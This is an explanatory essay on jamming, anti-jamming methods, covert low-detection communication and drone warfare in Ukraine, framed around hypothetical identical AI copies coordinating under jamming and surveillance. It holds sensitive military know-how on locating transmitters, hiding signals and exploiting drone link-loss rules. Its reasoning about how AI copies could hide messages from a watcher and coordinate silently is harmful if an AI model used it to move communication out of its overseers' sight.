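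Near the ground, reflections make signals weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the jammer's position matters even more. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, considers two 5-watt radios 3 kilometres apart, with an 8-watt jammer 4 kilometres from one of them. The other radio would have to come within 2.5 kilometres of that one for its signal to arrive as strongly as the jammer's. This maximum distance falls to 1.9 kilometres if the jammer moves a kilometre closer, and rises to 3.1 kilometres if it moves a kilometre away, in which case the radios are already close enough. In the example of the copy and the 10-watt jammer, the fourth-power law would raise the ratio from 30 to 50 dB.

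### The capacity that jamming leaves

Claude Shannon's capacity formula gives the highest rate at which a link can carry data with almost no errors. If the jamming counts as noise, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{J + N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the width of the spectrum in hertz and $N$ is the ordinary noise in the receiver. With 20 MHz of spectrum and a jammer 1,000 times as strong as the signal, $N$ hardly matters and the capacity is 29 kilobits per second.

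When the jamming is much stronger than the signal, the capacity is roughly $1.44\,B\,S/J$, where $B$ is the bandwidth, $S$ is the signal power and $J$ is the jamming power. Jamming that is ten times as strong cuts the capacity to a tenth, but no finite amount of jamming cuts it to zero, so in principle a jammed link becomes slower long before it becomes useless.

The formula holds against any jammer of limited power if the sender and receiver share enough secret random numbers, according to a proof by Hughes and Narayan cited in *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* (2012). Csiszár and Narayan proved that without such a secret, the guaranteed capacity is zero once the jammer is at least as strong as the sender. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) explains that a jammer that strong can make its signal look like a real transmission, so the receiver cannot tell which signal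 is real. A Ukrainian officer interviewed by Laichter and Moroziuk in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) compares this to playing a second rapper at the same speed to someone trying to follow the first.

In the example, the jammer is far stronger than the sender, so without a secret key the copies cannot count on any of the 29 kilobits per second. The key can be short, since *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* proves that its length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the message length. The copies can load keys before they set off. Their weights would make a poor key, because an enemy who captured one copy would have the weights of all of them. The enemy would also have any radio key that the captured copy shared with the others.

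### Spreading and hopping

Direct-sequence spreading uses such a key. The sender multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of shorter symbols called chips, so the signal occupies far more spectrum than the data need. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the same sequence. This makes the sender's chips add together again but spreads out the jamming, which does not match the sequence, so the receiver can filter out most of the jamming.

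The protection gained in this way is the processing gain, which is about equal to the number of chips per bit. USAFA ECE's lesson gives 18 dB for 64 chips, 30 dB for 1,000, and a typical range of 10 to 60 dB. *EW 102* subtracts the system's losses and the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver needs at the end, which leaves the jamming margin:

$$M_J = G_p - L_{\text{sys}} - \text{SNR}_{\text{out}}.$$

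All the terms are in decibels, and $M_J$ is the largest jamming-to-signal ratio that the link can survive.

The copy 10 kilometres away faces a ratio of 30 dB. If its receiver needs 10 dB after processing and there are no losses, the link needs a processing gain of 40 dB, or 10,000 chips per bit. With 20 MHz of spectrum, that leaves a data rate of

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 2{,}000 \text{ bits per second}.$$

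Spreading therefore requires a lower data rate, or more spectrum if any is available. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that spreading makes radios more complex and uses more energy, which limits its use in small battery-powered devices.

Frequency hopping moves the signal from channel to channel in an order set by a shared key. *Objective 3.10* describes SINCGARS, the US military's main combat radio, which hops more than 100 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz, and Bluetooth, which hops 1,600 times a second among 79 channels. A jammer that doesn't know the order can spread its power across all the channels at once. According to USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, covering ten times as much spectrum leaves about a tenth of the power in the channel the signal is using.

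A reactive jammer searches for the current channel and transmits only when it finds a signal. Each SINCGARS hop lasts up to 10 milliseconds, while reactive jammers built for Wi-Fi have to respond within about 4 microseconds. A jammer that finds the right channel therefore has plenty of time to jam the hop. In a Wi-Fi experiment that Pirayesh and Zeng describe, reactive jamming cut the network's throughput by 80%, and hopping restored it to 60% of the unjammed level. Hopping requires both ends to keep their clocks synchronised.

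### What two kilobits per second can carry

The jammed link would carry 62 token IDs per second at four bytes each. An 18-bit ID is enough for a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and would raise the rate to about 110 per second. Neon generates text at about that speed, so the link could transmit its output in real time.

The link is too slow for sending internal state. The KV cache for a single token of Qwen 3 8B would take ten minutes to send, and the link could carry the IDs of 65,000 tokens in that time. A camera frame compressed to a tenth of its original size would take 41 minutes. A 500-token report would take 4.5 seconds, and a ten-token order would take less than a tenth of a second.

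Copies have the same model at both ends of the link, so the sender could shorten messages further by leaving out whatever the receiver's model would predict. But one wrong bit in a message compressed this way can garble everything after it. A safer method is to number the likely orders before departure. One byte can then identify any of 256 orders, and sending it would take under half a second even at 20 bits per second.

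A Wi-Fi link can withstand more jamming by sending data more slowly. Pirayesh and Zeng report tests of an older standard, 802.11b, in which the fastest setting, 11 megabits per second, failed once the signal was less than 1.6 times as strong as the jamming. The slowest, 1 megabit per second, worked until the jamming was five times as strong as the signal. Cutting the data rate to an eleventh therefore let the link tolerate about eight times as much jamming. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen reports a similar pattern from Ukraine, where drones' control links have held up better than their wideband video.

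But Wi-Fi of this kind has no slower setting, so at 30 dB it would carry no data. A link can work through such jamming only if the radio was designed to run at a few kilobits per second. The copies also need to agree in advance when to switch to the lower rate, because a jammed receiver may have no way to signal that it needs it.

A jammer can also break a link abruptly by attacking the first symbols of each packet, which the receiver uses to synchronise. If the receiver cannot find the start of a packet, it loses the whole packet. These attacks use little energy, but the most precise ones require knowing the network's timing, which Pirayesh and Zeng consider hard to obtain in practice.

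### Power, codes and antennas

The simplest defence is to transmit with more power. Ten times the power gives ten times the data rate, but the copy in the example would need 10 kilowatts to reach the full 20 megabits per second that its spectrum allows. A small drone cannot supply that much, and the enemy can raise the jammer's power too. A stronger signal also makes the sender easier to locate.

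Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that the receiver can repair errors. They are especially useful with frequency hopping because they can restore data lost on jammed channels. Against steady jamming, a good code reduces the 10 dB that the receiver needs after processing, but Shannon's limit still caps the data rate. In the example, even a perfect code would raise the rate from 2 to at most 29 kilobits per second.

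Error-correcting codes add bits and delay, since the receiver has to wait for a whole block before decoding it. Pirayesh and Zeng recommend LDPC codes for packets of several thousand bits, where they come close to Shannon's limit. At 2 kilobits per second, such a packet takes a second or more to send, so the sender of a short order would have to use a weaker code or accept a longer delay. Short packets do better against jamming that comes in bursts because each is less likely to be hit, but every packet needs its own header.

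A directional antenna concentrates power towards the partner and picks up little from other directions. An antenna with a gain of 20 dB, such as a dish half a metre across at Wi-Fi frequencies, makes the signal 100 times as strong. With one at each end and the jammer outside both beams, the signal gains 40 dB, enough to restore the full 20 megabits per second. Each copy has to track its partner's position and keep the antenna pointed there, which is difficult on a small moving vehicle. If the jammer is in line with the partner, the receiving antenna strengthens the jamming too.

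A null-steering receiver combines the signals from several antennas so that the jammer's cancel out. Pirayesh and Zeng describe a test in which a receiver decoded Wi-Fi signals although the jamming was 20 dB stronger, without prior information about the jammer's signal path. Each additional jammer generally requires another antenna, and the method fails if the jammer and the sender are in nearly the same direction. Every antenna also needs its own receiving circuits, and the computer has to keep adjusting how the signals are combined as the vehicles move.

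### Relays, lasers and cables

Relays shorten the distance each signal has to cover. Suppose the jammer is on the far side of the receiver, in line with the sender, and a third copy with a 1-watt radio hovers on the line between sender and receiver, 2.3 kilometres from the receiver. Each hop could carry 37 kilobits per second. The two hops have to share the spectrum, so the relay passes on about 19 kilobits per second, more than nine times the direct rate. A relay halfway between sender and receiver would pass on less because the second hop would still be 5 kilometres long.

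The table compares these defences with some ways the jammer's position can improve. Unless stated otherwise, the spectrum is 20 MHz and the receiver needs 10 dB after processing.

| Situation | Jamming-to-signal ratio | Data rate | Token IDs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 dB | 2 kbit/s | 110 |
| Sender uses 10 W | 20 dB | 20 kbit/s | 1,100 |
| One well-placed relay | 17 dB on each hop | 19 kbit/s | 1,000 |
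| Null removes 20 dB of jamming | 10 dB | 200 kbit/s | 11,000 |
| 20 dB antennas at both ends | −10 dB | 20 Mbit/s | 1.1 million |
| Jammer uses 100 W | 40 dB | 200 bit/s | 11 |
| Jammer moves to 100 m | 50 dB | 20 bit/s | 1 |
| All antennas near the ground | 50 dB | 20 bit/s | 1 |

In a mesh network, every member can relay messages, so a message can take another route when jamming blocks the first. *Energy-Efficient Routing in Wireless Networks in the Presence of Jamming* (2014) notes that separate routes do not necessarily fail independently. One jammer can disrupt several routes at once, particularly where they converge on the same receiver. Relaying also uses transmission time and adds delay, and someone has to place the relays where they are useful and keep them there.

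Laser links avoid radio jamming. A laser beam that spreads by a ten-thousandth of a radian is only about a metre wide after 10 kilometres, and a jammer would have to shine its own light into the receiver's narrow field of view. Such links can carry gigabits per second, enough for caches and weights. But they need a clear line of sight and precise pointing, and clouds, fog or smoke can block them. Copies that rely on lasers would benefit from a slow radio link as a backup.

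A fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming and has a high data rate, so it suits fixed sites. Some drones in Ukraine unwind one behind them as they fly. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the cable can break. The cable also connects the drone to only one place, so copies have to communicate with each other through whatever is at the other end. Cables are of little use between ships or aircraft that move freely.

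### Why satellite navigation is so easy to jam

Vehicles also depend on radio to know where they are. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so almost any jammer on Earth is much closer to the receiver. A satellite's antenna focuses its power, making its signal as strong as that of a roughly 500-watt source radiating equally in all directions. Even so, the signal from a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometres from the receiver would arrive 8,000 times as strong (39 dB).

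Even without a jammer, the GPS signal is weaker than the receiver's own noise, and a receiver can recover it only by using its spreading code. Overcoming the noise uses some of the processing gain, which leaves less to counter jamming. The operators cannot move the satellites closer, and a receiver cannot request a slower data rate or a repeated message. The code of the basic civilian signal is also public, so an enemy can spoof it by transmitting a convincing imitation that makes the receiver calculate a false position.

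Null-steering antennas help protect satellite navigation because the satellites are overhead and many jammers are near the horizon, but Schwennesen says they are expensive and need a lot of processing power. Losing satellite navigation can also harm the copies' other links. Many radios take their time from GPS, and a frequency-hopping radio that loses it must rely on its own clock, which slowly drifts from its partner's.

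### Whether greater intelligence helps

Researchers now train programs to choose a radio's settings, such as its channel, power and data rate. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks* (2025), older methods based on game theory often require advance knowledge of the jamming pattern and may fail when the jammer keeps changing it. Reinforcement learning instead develops a policy by trial and error.

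*Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulated a swarm of ten sender-receiver pairs facing a reactive jammer. The jammer measured the power on one channel at a time, then stayed or moved on, with one set of fixed probabilities if the power had passed a threshold and another if it hadn't. During training, a central program could use the jammer's state and the total power on every channel. Afterwards, each pair chose its own channel and transmit power based on what its receiver could measure.

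With ten channels, the pairs did nearly as well as an ideal controller that always knew where the jammer was. With four channels they fell further behind, and even the ideal controller could let only three pairs transmit at full power. A fourth transmitted on the jammed channel, too quietly to trigger the jammer, and the other six had to stay silent. In a further test where distant pairs could use the same channel at the same time, the trained policy beat two simple rules by more than 50% with ten pairs on four channels.

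The jammer in these simulations followed a fixed rule, but jammers can also learn. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) describes a jamming program that adjusts several settings at once and, in simulation, outperformed earlier learning jammers. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that defenders can try to mislead such a jammer with decoy signals, or by having senders deliberately choose poor settings to spoil its predictions. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage one side gains is temporary because the other eventually finds a countermeasure.

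Better software on both sides does not change Shannon's limit. With the same power, positions, antennas and spectrum, no design can guarantee the copy in the example more than 29 kilobits per second. If its task and the enemy allowed, a more intelligent copy could move from 10 kilometres to 1 kilometre from its partner, which would raise the data rate from 2 to 200 kilobits per second. It could also choose better which few facts to send.

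A Bluetooth radio changes channel 14 times while Neon generates one token, so a smaller program would have to make the radio's fast decisions, as with motor control. The large model could still decide where to fly and what to report.

An enemy who obtained the weights that identical copies share could run the same policy to predict which channel they would choose next. Random choices make this harder. In a study that Pirayesh and Zeng report, a sender that picked its data rate at random forced a jammer to use three times as much energy for the same effect. If the copies generate their random choices from a shared secret key, they can predict each other's choices but the enemy cannot.

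## Why transmitting gives a position away

Raising the transmit power helps a copy overcome jamming, but it also makes the copy easier to find. An enemy who locates a transmitter can destroy it with a drone or artillery. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the enemy only has to detect the signal, not read it. A copy with a working link may therefore be better off not using it.

### From a faint signal to a position

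The simplest detector, an energy detector, measures the average power in a band and raises an alarm when there is more than noise alone would explain. It needs no knowledge of the sender's code. Noise fluctuates, however, so a faint signal can escape notice for a while. If the noise power is $\sigma^2$ and the detector averages $n$ independent readings, noise alone makes the average vary by about

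$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

A receiver can detect a weak transmission by averaging many readings of the power it picks up. Noise makes this average vary randomly, and the variation shrinks as the number of readings grows. With 100 readings, its standard deviation is 14% of the noise power, so a signal with 1% of the noise power goes undetected. With a million readings, it is 0.14%, and the same signal is easy to detect. A receiver that covers 20 MHz can take a million readings in 25 milliseconds.

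An enemy can locate a sender with direction finders, which work out a signal's bearing by comparing how it reaches several antennas. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a manual on electromagnetic warfare, distinguishes a single bearing, which gives an approximate direction, from a "cut", where two bearings cross at a general location, and a "fix", which is more precise and usually takes three. An error of two degrees moves the bearing line by 350 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres, so additional bearings help a lot. A single aircraft can take several bearings along its flight path if the sender keeps transmitting.

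Another method uses arrival times. Receivers at different distances from the sender get the same signal at slightly different moments, and for any two of them

$$t_1 - t_2 = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{c}.$$

The difference between a signal's arrival times at two receivers places the sender somewhere on a curve, and a third receiver adds another curve that crosses it. Rohde & Schwarz's *TDOA and AOA hybrid geolocation system*, a manufacturer's page, notes that the receivers need timing accurate to nanoseconds. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds shifts the calculated difference in distance by 30 metres.

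These methods work only on signals that the enemy's receivers pick up. According to *Comparison of Time-Difference-of-Arrival and Angle-of-Arrival Methods of signal geolocation*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, no fixed system can realistically detect all signals across a large city. A short message sent among thousands of civilian ones may escape attention, but the same message sent from an empty stretch of sea would probably be noticed.

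### The square-root law

Low-probability-of-detection methods try to keep a signal below the noise at the enemy's receiver. Spreading the signal over more spectrum, which also protects against jamming, lowers its power at each frequency. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that over $n$ uses of a noisy channel, a sender can reliably transmit only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits while keeping a watcher's detector little better than guessing. If the sender tries to exceed this limit as $n$ grows, either a watcher with just an energy detector becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can no longer decode it reliably.

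Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, explain why. Over $n$ uses, the watcher receives a total noise energy of about $n\sigma_w^2$, give or take an amount proportional to $\sigma_w^2\sqrt{n}$. The sender's energy has to stay within that variation, so for some constant $k$ its power per use can be at most

$$P = \frac{k\,\sigma_w^2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The longer the watcher listens, the more quietly the sender has to transmit to avoid detection. Over $n$ uses of the channel, the power per use has to fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For such weak signals, the number of bits per use is proportional to the power, so the total number of bits is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

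Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, work out the constant. The largest number of hidden bits is about

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2 \ln 2}\sqrt{\delta n},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the noise at the watcher and at the intended receiver, and $\delta$ limits how much the signal may change the statistics of what the watcher receives. With $\delta = 0.02$, the watcher's rates of false alarms and missed detections still add up to at least 90%, compared with 100% for pure guessing. The table applies this to a 20 MHz link, which offers 40 million channel uses per second, with equal noise and equal signal strength at both receivers.

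| Time the sender transmits | Hidden bits in total | Average data rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,300 | 1,300 bit/s |
| 100 seconds | 13,000 | 130 bit/s |
| 2.8 hours | 130,000 | 13 bit/s |
| 12 days | 1.3 million | 1.3 bit/s |

In each row the sender has 100 times as many channel uses as in the row above but can hide only ten times as many bits, so the average data rate falls towards zero. Hiding one 500-token report takes two and a half minutes, and hiding ten takes more than four hours. The 5.9-gigabyte KV cache from the earlier example would take 42 million years.

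A copy can hide more bits if the watcher is farther away than its partner. In free space, a watcher ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the power, so the copy can hide 100 times as many bits in the same time. More bandwidth helps less, since 100 times as much lets the copy hide only ten times as many bits.

### What the law assumes

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley assume that the noise is Gaussian with a constant average power, and that the sender and receiver share a secret. In one of their schemes, the secret is a random list of about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ channel uses, plus random bits that scramble the message. The receiver looks only at the listed uses, while the watcher has to search all $n$, which contain mostly noise. The secret is longer than the message, but copies can load it before they set off. Later schemes need no secret if the intended receiver has less noise than the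 watcher.

The sender also benefits if the listener doesn't know when the transmission will occur. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014) showed in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* that secretly choosing one of $T$ time slots raises the limit to about $\sqrt{n \log T}$. A one-second message that could be sent at any time of day has 86,400 possible slots, which raises the limit by only about a factor of three, ignoring constants.

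A much larger gain is possible if the watcher does not know how strong the noise should be. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) gives reasons why this is common, such as temperature changes and calibration errors. The watcher then cannot tell whether a little extra power is a signal or noise, so the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to $n$. But a watcher can often measure the noise during quiet periods, and then the square-root law applies again.

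Sobers, Bash and colleagues proved in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) that a jammer can prevent this by varying its power at random, even if it does not know when the sender transmits. They suggest that an enemy's own jamming might provide this cover. But an enemy who knows exactly what its jammer is sending could subtract most of that signal, and in the analysis by Ahmadi and colleagues only the remaining noise hides the sender.

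*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists further exceptions, such as a second transmitter that cooperates with the sender, but the law still holds for the ordinary Gaussian channel. Most exceptions depend on the enemy not knowing something, and the copies usually cannot check what the enemy knows.

### Emission control

Armed forces mostly rely on emission control, which means restricting their transmissions so that an enemy cannot detect or locate them. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares it to a dimmer rather than an on/off switch. At the strictest setting, a fleet turns off every radar, radio and beacon, and its ships signal with lamps. At a less strict setting, a warship uses only the kind of navigation radar that thousands of civilian ships carry, so that it blends in. A fleet can also let one ship, possibly uncrewed, run its radar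 and pass the results to the others, which stay silent.

McGovern (2025), in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, similarly advises US Army units to use the lowest power that works, prepare messages before transmitting, put hills between themselves and the enemy, and place antennas more than a kilometre from the command post if possible. A directional antenna reduces the risk further. With the 20 dB antenna from the jamming example, a copy can transmit at a hundredth of the power, and an enemy well outside the beam receives very little.

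Short bursts give direction finders less time to take bearings, but an enemy can still detect them, because sending a 500-token report in one second takes far more power than the square-root law allows for a hidden transmission. Bursts protect the sender only if the enemy is not watching the right frequency at that moment or cannot respond before the sender has moved. The naval article recommends fixed communication windows, while McGovern warns against regular patterns. Copies can follow both pieces of advice by calculating irregular windows from a shared secret key.

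Radio silence makes coordination harder. According to McGovern, commanders under strict emission control are less able to direct movements and receive fewer updates, and the risk of firing on their own side rises when vehicles stop reporting their positions. He therefore considers strict emission control better suited to defence and logistics than to a combined attack, where units have to keep adjusting to each other.

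A large force can still move without transmitting. In a 1988 exercise in Germany, the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 kilometres in 42 hours under radio listening silence, in which units may receive but not transmit. The division had rehearsed the move, and teams at refuelling and repair stops directed traffic and passed on the few necessary reports. However, it was not under fire and knew its three routes in advance.

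### Orders without replies

Receiving requires almost no transmission, so a silent unit can still take orders. For example, very low frequency radio (3 to 30 kilohertz) penetrates seawater to a depth of ten metres or more, and a submarine can receive it with a trailing wire or a buoy below the surface. The transmitters are huge land installations that a submarine could not carry, and to reply by ordinary radio it would have to raise an antenna and risk detection.

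Such a broadcast is slow, but fast enough to change a group's plan. At 100 bits per second, it would carry five or six token IDs per second, so a ten-token order would take about two seconds and a 500-token report a minute and a half. If the station also transmits filler when it has no orders to send, the enemy cannot tell from the volume of traffic that an operation is about to begin.

Because the copies do not report back, they can have a fairly recent picture of the centre's intentions while the centre has an old picture of theirs. The centre cannot confirm that an order has arrived, so it has to repeat important ones. It also cannot learn that an order no longer makes sense where the copy is. The naval article recommends mission command, in which the commander states the aim and the officer on the scene decides how to achieve it. Copies would need similar freedom, and their shared policy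 would help the centre predict how they might use it.

### Attacks on transmitters in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used radio signals to find targets. McGovern reports that Russian forces have used direction finders to locate Ukrainian drone control stations and then fired on them with artillery. Armada International cites anecdotal evidence that Russian forces can turn a located military signal into an artillery target within minutes. The Lexington Institute's *Lessons From Ukraine* reports that Ukraine used signal detection and eavesdropping to target senior Russian officers.

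Response time matters because a sender can move. If shells arrive three minutes after a transmission, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second could be 1.8 kilometres away. A command post with many people and cables cannot leave that quickly. Ukrainian command posts are usually 2 to 5 kilometres from the front, and the U.S. Army's *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* recommends putting them in basements, partly because basements mask radio emissions.

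Drone crews are valuable enough that both armies hunt them. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian general whose corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found. Rubicon is a Russian unit that specialises in hunting drone crews. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had struck four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). A strike alone does not show that a signal gave the post away, because drones and satellites also photograph such sites, and a post that sends no radio signals is still easy to see if vehicles are parked outside.

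### Whether an update is worth the risk

The US Army's field manual, quoted in CRFS's *Tactical EMCON Risks*, tells leaders to balance the risk to the force against the risk to the mission. A copy faces the same choice with each message. Suppose the message gets through with probability $q$ and is then worth $V$ to the group, while transmitting leads with probability $p$ to a loss of $L$. The copy should transmit if

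$$qV > pL.$$

If half of the messages get through and one transmission in 50 leads to the loss of a boat, an update that arrives must be worth more than 4% of a boat to justify sending it. A routine position report may not be worth that much. When the first supply boat finds mines in the north harbour, the boat should send a short message and then move away, because the message could save nine others.

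Copies with the same weights can apply this rule more consistently than human crews, some of whom will report too often and others too rarely. But if ten copies see the same convoy, all ten may decide to report it and reveal their positions. They need a way to choose one sender, such as an order of precedence derived from their shared key. An enemy who has captured the weights could also work out what events would make the copies transmit, and stage one.

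If copies follow a consistent rule about when to report, the centre can infer that a silent copy has probably seen nothing worth the risk of reporting, unless the copy is jammed or destroyed. The centre's information still goes out of date. After a day without a report, the drifting boat from the earlier example would typically be about 3 kilometres from its last known position, if it was still afloat.

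## Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

Most drone pilots in Ukraine lose their drone if they stop transmitting. They usually fly FPV (first-person view) drones, small aircraft carrying an explosive charge, which the pilot steers while watching the drone's video through goggles. Commands have to reach the drone and video has to reach the pilot, ideally until impact. Both armies jam these links every day, which makes the war the largest test so far of machines whose communications an enemy is trying to disrupt. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, drone makers and Australian specialists.

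### What a drone does when the link fails

The video and control links can fail separately, so a pilot may still be able to steer the drone without seeing where it is going, or receive its video without being able to steer it. A jammer near the target mainly threatens the control link, because that link's receiver is on the drone.

Depending on its programming, a jammed drone may keep flying or turn back towards the last place where it had a stable signal, according to Laichter and Moroziuk. An officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade, who goes by the call sign Secret, told them how his units exploit drones that turn back. By switching the jamming on and off, they make the drone turn back and then move forward again, and can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel.

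For a time, Secret's unit also brought drones down by posing as their operator. It sent a drone a command to disconnect and reconnect. The drone disconnected from its real controller, failed to find another and fell to the ground.

Turning back is a sensible rule if links fail by accident, but an enemy who knows the rule can exploit it. Copies of one AI would share any such weakness, so an enemy who learned how one copy reacts to a lost link could exploit all of them the same way. But unlike a drone with a fixed rule, a capable copy might notice that its signal had come and gone five times over the same field.

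Jamming can also help even when it doesn't bring drones down, because drones that detour around a jammer have less range left for the rest of their mission. Secret showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up a new system, and the drones had begun to avoid the position.

### How many drones jamming stops

Russia was losing 45% of its drones to electronic warfare, according to an estimate from late 2024. That figure is now out of date, because both sides have since fielded many drones that do not need a radio link. Most of the later figures cover all air defences together. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) gave a similar figure for some air defence units six weeks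 earlier. One row of the table covers only the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia also builds and sends hundreds of kilometres into Ukraine.

| Date | Side and drone type | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Russian drones of all types | over 90% intercepted | Molloy |
| May 2026 | Russian Shahed-type drones | 92% intercepted | Molloy |
| May 2026 | Ukrainian drones | 9,418 shot down | Russia's defence ministry, quoted by Molloy |
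| October 2026 | Russian jet-powered drones | around 80% intercepted by some units | Euronews |
| December 2026 | Russian jet-powered drones | 80% shot down | Ukraine's commander-in-chief, quoted by Fenbert |

All of these numbers come from armies or governments at war, and none measures jamming's share. The Russian count is especially hard to interpret without knowing how many drones Ukraine launched that month. Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade says that interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones in the air, account for one in three Russian air targets destroyed. That leaves at most two thirds for missiles, guns, aircraft and jamming combined. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) likewise describes the air war of 2026 as a contest between Russian attack drones, some of them jet-powered, and Ukrainian interceptors.

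Jamming losses among FPV drones at the front are hard to count, because a pilot whose picture freezes often cannot tell whether a jammer, a tree or a bullet was responsible. The effort both sides have put into getting around jamming is better evidence of how much it hurts them.

### Keeping the radio link alive

The easiest response to jamming is to change frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. During 2024 and 2025 drones came to use a wider range, from 300 or 400 megahertz up to 1,200. A 100-watt jammer that spread its power evenly from 300 to 1,200 megahertz would put only about 2 watts into any 20-megahertz band. An army therefore needs many more jammers to cover the whole range, and Molloy reports that coverage along the front still has gaps.

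A 20-watt jammer module could be effective in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel was often not worth using. In free space, that increase alone would extend a jammer's reach by a factor of 1.6, but links that are more resistant to jamming have offset some of that gain. Some newer jammers are reactive and concentrate their power on the frequency a drone is using.

Pilots have also moved from analogue to digital video. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch an analogue picture and work out where the drone was heading. Digital links can hop between frequencies, which makes them harder to intercept and jam. A drone maker told Molloy that Ukrainian pilots also exploit the timing of a Russian jamming system called Shtora, which jams for 15 seconds, pauses and starts again.

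One soldier described changes every week and said that a lesson from one unit has to reach the others quickly. Copies of one AI would have an advantage here, because a workaround that one copy found would suit all the others with the same equipment, though they would still need a link to receive it.

Where hills or distance weaken the signal, a second drone can hover between the ground station and the FPV drone and rebroadcast the pilot's commands. This relay drone needs its own crew. According to the drone maker, one attack may also involve a pilot, a technician, a driver, an explosives specialist and a team flying reconnaissance.

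Other pilots control their drones through mobile networks that the enemy would rather not jam. Some drones over Ukraine carry SIM cards for Ukrainian networks. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched FPV drones from trucks near Russian air bases and steered them through Russian mobile networks. The delay on those networks was sometimes long, so an autopilot kept each drone stable while the pilot decided where it should go. Motor controllers on a Mars rover similarly handle low-level control for the engineers on Earth.

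### Satellite terminals

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, lets Ukrainian crews send video and commands when jamming blocks their local radio links. Ukraine also uses satellite links for its naval drones. Some of these carry several FPV drones close to the coast and launch them there, behind much of the Russian jamming.

According to the drone maker in Molloy, the Starlink satellites are hard to jam but the terminals are not. Each terminal relies on a small built-in satellite navigation receiver to synchronise with the network, and jamming that receiver can disable the whole terminal. Ukrainian engineers get around this by feeding the receiver artificial position data. This is one maker's description, without test results, but the weakness it identifies is general. An enemy can disable a strong link by attacking a much weaker one that it depends on.

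A satellite link can also fail without jamming. In October 2026, restrictions on US satellite services showed how much Ukraine relied on American technology, Euronews reported. AI copies that communicate through someone else's satellites would need the owner's continued consent as well as a clear signal.

Ukraine has come to depend more on communication links where they work. The first confirmed interception by a remotely operated interceptor took place on 24 March 2026. A month later the defence minister said that the pilots could be hundreds or even thousands of kilometres from the target. Another of Molloy's interviewees, whose brigade uses 14 types of interceptor, said that all the producers were working on fully autonomous ones but "they are not there yet", which suggests that a distant human pilot with a good link is still better than the software.

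### Replacing radio with cable

Many front-line units still use human pilots but have replaced the radio link with fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, and jammers cannot affect the signals inside. The electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, first documented a Russian fibre-optic drone in March 2024, and Ukrainian forces copied it within a week. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

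The price of cable delayed the use of fibre-optic drones. The drone maker says his company built its first in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 20 kilometres would have cost $40,000, about as much as a Shahed attack drone. Both armies later bought spools from China, and Ukraine has since started producing its own fibre. In January 2026 the drones' usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later cases of 40 to 50 kilometres, and reports of Russian attempts to reach 65.

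A drone controlled through a cable can fly along corridors, down stairs and into tunnels, where a radio drone would lose its signal. It can also land beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. It sends no radio signals that would warn the people it is watching.

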